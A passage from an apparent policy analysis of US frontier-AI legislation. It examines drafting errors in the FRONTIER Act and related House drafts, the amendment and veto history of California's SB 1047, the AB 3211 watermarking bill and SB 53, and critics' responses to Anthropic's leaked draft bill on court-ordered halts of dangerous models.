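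Developers could challenge the duty to publish safety information as compelled speech, an argument that the trade group NetChoice has used against state laws. If they won, the federal duties might disappear while the ban on state laws remained, and the public would lose what it was meant to get in exchange for the ban. The reverse could also happen. Lawyers for a state could answer that section 121 gives the need for "uniform Federal oversight" as the reason for preemption, so Congress would not have wanted one without the other. That might persuade a court, but a sentence linking the provisions would make the argument unnecessary. It would also discourage companies from suing, since winning would bring the state laws back.

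The third fault was in the definition of a "frontier developer". A company qualified only if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. For a "large" frontier developer, the revenue threshold was $500 million. The author noted, and the bill's text confirms, that a lab with billions from investors but no sales would have no obligations under these definitions. The author's example was Safe Superintelligence, the company of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which had raised more than $3 billion.

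The definition of "affiliate" could widen the gap. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary", whereas similar laws usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the definition excludes a corporation that owns a lab directly, so that corporation's revenue does not count. A court would probably resist that reading, but the sponsors could prevent the argument by adding one word.

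### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Two days after the article appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under this bill, a company needs no minimum revenue to count as an ordinary frontier developer, so Safe Superintelligence would have to publish information about its models and report safety incidents once it trained a model above the compute threshold.

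The gap is only partly closed, however. A developer counts as "large", and so must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has had revenue above $50 million. A lab with no revenue stays in the lightest category even if it spends $20 billion. Requiring either condition instead of both would fix this, but it would also bring in companies with ordinary revenue and little AI spending unless the revenue threshold were raised.

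The article probably did not cause the change. It appeared around July 21, the date in the file name of the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), and the bill's pages are time-stamped the morning of July 22. Other readers had seven weeks to comment. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvements. The Office of Rep. Obernolte quoted a cosponsor, Scott Franklin, praising the use of development spending to decide who is covered.

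Removing the revenue requirement also made an old question about fine-tuning more important. Both House texts count the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 FLOP, which settles the doubt about whether Acme's further training would count. But the FRONTIER Act includes work that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a small company spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model that already exceeds the threshold. The better reading is that the company is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have trained a model with that much computing power. But the contrary reading is possible because the original run is part of the total. Under the June draft, the $50 million revenue requirement would have excluded the company.

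The rewriting also introduced errors in the bill's cross-references. For the compute threshold, the bill refers to "subsection (l)" of its definitions, but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. The twelfth definition is the one on frontier models, and "l" is the twelfth letter, so someone evidently changed the letters to numbers and forgot to update the references. At least seven of these references in the first 16 pages have the same fault. A court could easily work out what they mean.

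The Canary author reported that the July bill still had no inseverability clause. The bill's preemption was narrower, covering transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it no longer expired after three years. If a challenge to the federal duties had succeeded, the preemption could have remained and displaced parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois indefinitely, with nothing in their place.

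Trahan then revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a section-by-section summary on November 19. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. That removes most of the danger, with or without an inseverability clause, because a state with stricter rules would keep them even if a court struck down the federal ones.

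### Reading with an AI model

The Canary author did not say which findings came from Fable and which from a person, so readers cannot tell from the article how well the model reads on its own. Working together for a week, the two compared distant parts of a very long draft, looked for missing provisions, and followed references between sections. They found, for example, that the draft never required a developer to show that the model it released was the one it had tested. The author proposed registering a digital fingerprint of the tested weights for auditors to compare with the released version.

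The author also compared the draft with H.R. 9363, another Obernolte bill that would set up a federal AI center. Both bills wrote over the same section of existing law, a conflict that someone reading each bill separately could easily miss. After five years, H.R. 9363 would also end both its center and the confidentiality rules for information that companies had shared, so their disclosures might then become public.

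The fraud claim shows where a person still needs to check such a reading. The figures were accurate and the inference looked obvious, but someone had to check the criminal code to see which fine the draft was changing. An AI model with access to the code could also do that if asked, but a person should still check the official text of both laws before publishing the result, because wrong claims about a bill spread as easily as correct ones.

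The article left out at least two drafting errors. Section 112 allows an auditor to refer violations to prosecutors "on the Director's own initiative", which makes sense only if the drafters meant the Director to make the referral. The same section protects auditors from most lawsuits, using language from a federal law on liability for vaccines and other emergency medical products. The drafters did not finish adapting that language, so someone suing an AI auditor over a death would have to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the victim.

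## Have close readings changed bills or opinions?

Bills often change soon after a critic finds fault with them, but the timing is weak evidence that the criticism caused the change, because drafters also hear from companies, committees and advocacy groups. Better evidence comes from people who explain why they changed a text or their minds. By that standard, a close reading of SB 1047 changed at least one prominent opinion, but a company's letter had more influence on the bill's final amendments. The clearest effect on a text came in October 2026, when critics of a leaked draft got its author to promise a revision.

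### Opinions

In April 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen published a short email from Ball about SB 1047 on the blog Marginal Revolution, under the title *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. Cowen added no comment. He evidently thought the email worth reading, but the post doesn't show that it persuaded him.

The email was less precise than Ball's newsletter. It said the bill concerned AI models that cause "tens of millions in damage", but the threshold was $500 million. It also suggested that using GPT-4 to write one phishing email against a wastewater plant might show a hazardous capability, without mentioning the threshold. Cowen's readers were not shown the clauses they would have needed to check these claims.

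Close readings helped persuade the blogger Scott Alexander to support California's AI bill. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he wrote that he "started out skeptical" because he distrusted the state's legislature and had seen people claim that the bill would ban open-source AI. He credited Mowshowitz's article in the magazine Asterisk and his May Q&A with showing that critics had misrepresented the bill. Alexander's views were already close to those of the bill's supporters, though, since he took catastrophic risks from AI seriously. After the veto, he called the supporters "our side".

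Alexander also quoted the clause requiring developers to "refrain from initiating training", which Mowshowitz had overlooked in February, and thought it needed clarifying. He found the definition of "full shutdown" a little ambiguous and reported that Asterisk had asked Wiener's office, which confirmed the narrower meaning. But he listed only three kinds of harm and omitted the vague fourth, threats "of comparable severity". This made the bill seem narrower than it was, whereas Cowen had made it seem broader.

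### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener made his last major changes to SB 1047 in August 2024, at the Appropriations Committee. Several of them addressed objections that close readers had raised months earlier.

| Before August | After | What readers had said |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Developers take "reasonable care" | Critics said nobody could prove a model safe; Mowshowitz thought the two standards close |
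| A false certification is perjury | No criminal penalties | Ball objected; Mowshowitz thought the risk negligible |
| A Frontier Model Division issues guidance | A nine-member board issues guidance, which is not mandatory | Ball objected |
| Sellers of computing power publish uniform prices | No such rule | Rinehart objected; Mowshowitz had doubts |
| Specific safety tests before training | Specific safety tests before release | Ball objected to judging a model that did not exist yet |
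| Large fines possible without harm | Large fines only after harm or an imminent risk | Mowshowitz already thought the penalties weak |

Read alone, this table could exaggerate Ball's influence on the bill. He and Mowshowitz both pointed to a letter that Anthropic had sent Wiener a few weeks earlier, offering to support the bill if he amended it. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was behind many of the changes, and Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that Wiener had adopted many of the company's proposals. Unlike a newsletter writer, Anthropic could offer Wiener the endorsement of a leading AI developer, and it did support the bill afterwards.

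Ball noted that Anthropic shared some of his concerns. He had published them first, so his reading may have reached the bill through the company, but that is a guess. Ball thought he had failed, and wrote that he was frustrated at not having found the words "to fix all this". Mowshowitz didn't ask for the change to the fines. He called it a big compromise and "rather scary" where the harm might be catastrophic.

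Ball still opposed the amended bill. He thought the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name", because companies would treat the new board's guidelines as rules whatever their legal force. He also feared that the bill would in effect impose strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. As he understood Anthropic's proposal, a developer's liability would have depended largely on how its safety plan compared with those of its peers. The final text made the plan one of several considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive". The bill would not have imposed strict liability, since a developer that had taken reasonable care would have met the standard. But Ball was right to worry about uncertainty, because a developer couldn't know in advance what a court would find reasonable.

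Some of his other objections look weaker when checked against the bill's text. He wrote that "critical harm" included giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that users could trick nearly any model into giving them. But the bill also required the attack to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. He warned that developers might have to give California classified results from tests done with the federal government. The bill did let the Attorney General demand an unredacted safety plan, but its duties did not apply where they conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and this exception would have covered some of these cases.

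Ball's main objection had little to do with the wording, and no amendment could have answered it. He conceded that if AI were already dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with it. But he didn't believe AI was that dangerous yet, and he thought policy should respond to known facts.

Mowshowitz called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He argued that a careless developer whose model caused a catastrophe would already lose in court under existing law. The bill mainly added transparency, through published safety plans, test results and yearly audits. He saw strict liability or a list of government-dictated tests as the alternatives, and he expected a much harsher law if legislators waited for a disaster.

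### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Most of the textual objections, from Ball and other critics, had instead been that the bill reached too far.

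Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely held Newsom's view, but the bill's history makes that view a little stronger than he suggested. The original bill included a performance test, which Ball had attacked on behalf of startups, and dropping it left the bill more exposed to Newsom's complaint. Still, the test compared models' general abilities, so it would have missed many of the specialized models Newsom had in mind.

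Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article against the "kill switch" misread the bill, but according to a report that Alexander quoted, it featured prominently in a letter from members of Congress and in Nancy Pelosi's statement against the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of AI advisers that included Li.

It is unclear whether any of this swayed Newsom. Alexander, citing anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, blamed the veto on the influence of rich donors such as the investor Ron Conway. Public opinion doesn't explain the veto, since Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

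### AB 3211, the watermarking bill

Ball and Mowshowitz both criticized another California bill that summer, AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. It would have required AI companies to mark their systems' output so that people could recognize it, and the Assembly had passed it unanimously. Mowshowitz read the text after seeing warnings from Ball and others, and concluded that the critics had understated how bad it was.

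The main duties fell on any "organization or individual" that made or substantially modified a generative AI system, with no minimum size. Providers had to put invisible watermarks in its output that were "as difficult to remove as possible", a much stricter standard than SB 1047's reasonable care. Providers had 24 hours to report a failure. Large online platforms had to label human work as well as AI work, with a spoken notice at the start and end of each audio clip. The maximum fine was the greater of $1 million or 5 percent of global revenue. Mowshowitz put the maximum for Meta at about $7 billion.

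The bill also required chatbots to get the user's consent before every conversation. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board Ball sits, he thought this would apply each time someone spoke to Siri. Mowshowitz hoped Siri would be exempt, because the bill excluded systems whose output nobody could mistake for human work. Ball worried more broadly that labels would make deepfakes more effective, because people would trust a fake that had no label.

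Mowshowitz's most serious charge was that one clause amounted to a ban on every existing text or image generator worth using. If an older system had no watermarking, its provider could keep offering it only by building a detector that recognized its output with 99 percent accuracy, or by proving that it could not produce anything that passed for human work. He thought both were impossible.

That is a slight overstatement. The clause applied to systems without watermarking, so a company running a model on its own servers could have added watermarks, if it could make them good enough. Open-weight models faced a more serious problem, because their developers can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, and the bill barred websites from hosting models that didn't watermark their output. Ball reached a similar conclusion from another requirement, a database of digital fingerprints for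 potentially deceptive content, which he thought open-weight developers could not maintain.

Wicks amended the bill in August, and it died in the Senate when the session ended that month. Both events followed the criticism, but nothing except the timing suggests that the criticism caused them.

### SB 53

After the veto, Ball proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and suggested audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains the last two. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a September hearing, *SB 53* (2025), traces it to a report by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto.

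Most of the law's duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers have lighter reporting duties. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

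The committee listed what the drafters had given up "to address opposition concerns":

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- a lower revenue threshold of $100 million
- a maximum fine of $10 million, now $1 million
- the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models used only in-house, which now go to the state as confidential summaries

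So opponents did change this text, although the committee didn't say whose argument led to which cut. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress were among those still opposed at the time.

SB 53 also avoids some of the problems that readers had found in SB 1047. Its definition of catastrophic risk has no open-ended category of "comparable severity". The harm must arise from "a single incident", so ordinary cybercrime can't add up to the threshold, as Quintin Pope had worried it might. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Wiener wrote both bills and went through the dispute over the first, so he probably had these arguments in mind, but the committee didn't credit them to any commentator.

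Ball was much friendlier to SB 53. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he gave it a roughly 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of September 2025, which it did. He doubted that mandatory disclosures would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." He had not necessarily changed his mind about SB 1047, since SB 53 left out the liability provisions that he thought would make frontier open-source AI so difficult.

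The cuts that made SB 53 easier to pass also made it a poor model for a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called it a good first step but found that it lacked a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, a minimum standard for those commitments, a way to update the law without new legislation, and emergency powers. A company that discovered a catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Much of the trouble with verification and updating comes from the missing audits and the Attorney General's lost power. ARI thought California could manage without the power to update because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but Congress can take years to amend a law.

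The committee's analysis supports ARI on standards, stating that SB 53 requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. While reading SB 1047, Mowshowitz had joked that Meta could submit a safety plan that only promised to laugh at safety. He added that the plan would meet that bill's definition but fail its next section, which required reasonable care and has no equivalent in SB 53.

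### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reported this the same day. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, and would let courts halt a model for 45 days.

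Critics who read the draft concluded that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop, even though it appeared to give the government a new power. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

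Even a weak new power would add to existing law, so the critics' conclusion depends on another provision. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. According to Hashim, it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. If so, the new power would be the only one left, and it would be difficult to use. Calvin then seems right that the draft would "likely" make blocking a model harder than it is today.

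Calvin's point about the balance of harms is less decisive. Before issuing an order, the court would need to find a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it could hardly ignore what might happen without the order.

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He answered the critics' objections one by one, so their influence is documented, although he was responding to many readers at once.

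Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted Cimino's reply at length and disputed it. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wanted the government to be able to block a model at once, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

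Cimino also defended the damage threshold as taken directly from California law. The figures match those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to help define the risks that a company must assess and write about. Anthropic's draft uses them to define what the government must show to be imminent before a court can stop a model. The company had proposed a lower bar in June, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

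Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold, but he offered only further dialogue on the burden of proof. Even his promise on preemption may not address the provision that worried critics most. He said the revision would make clearer that states can regulate "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". A state could then require Anthropic to have an off switch but still have no power to order the company to use it.
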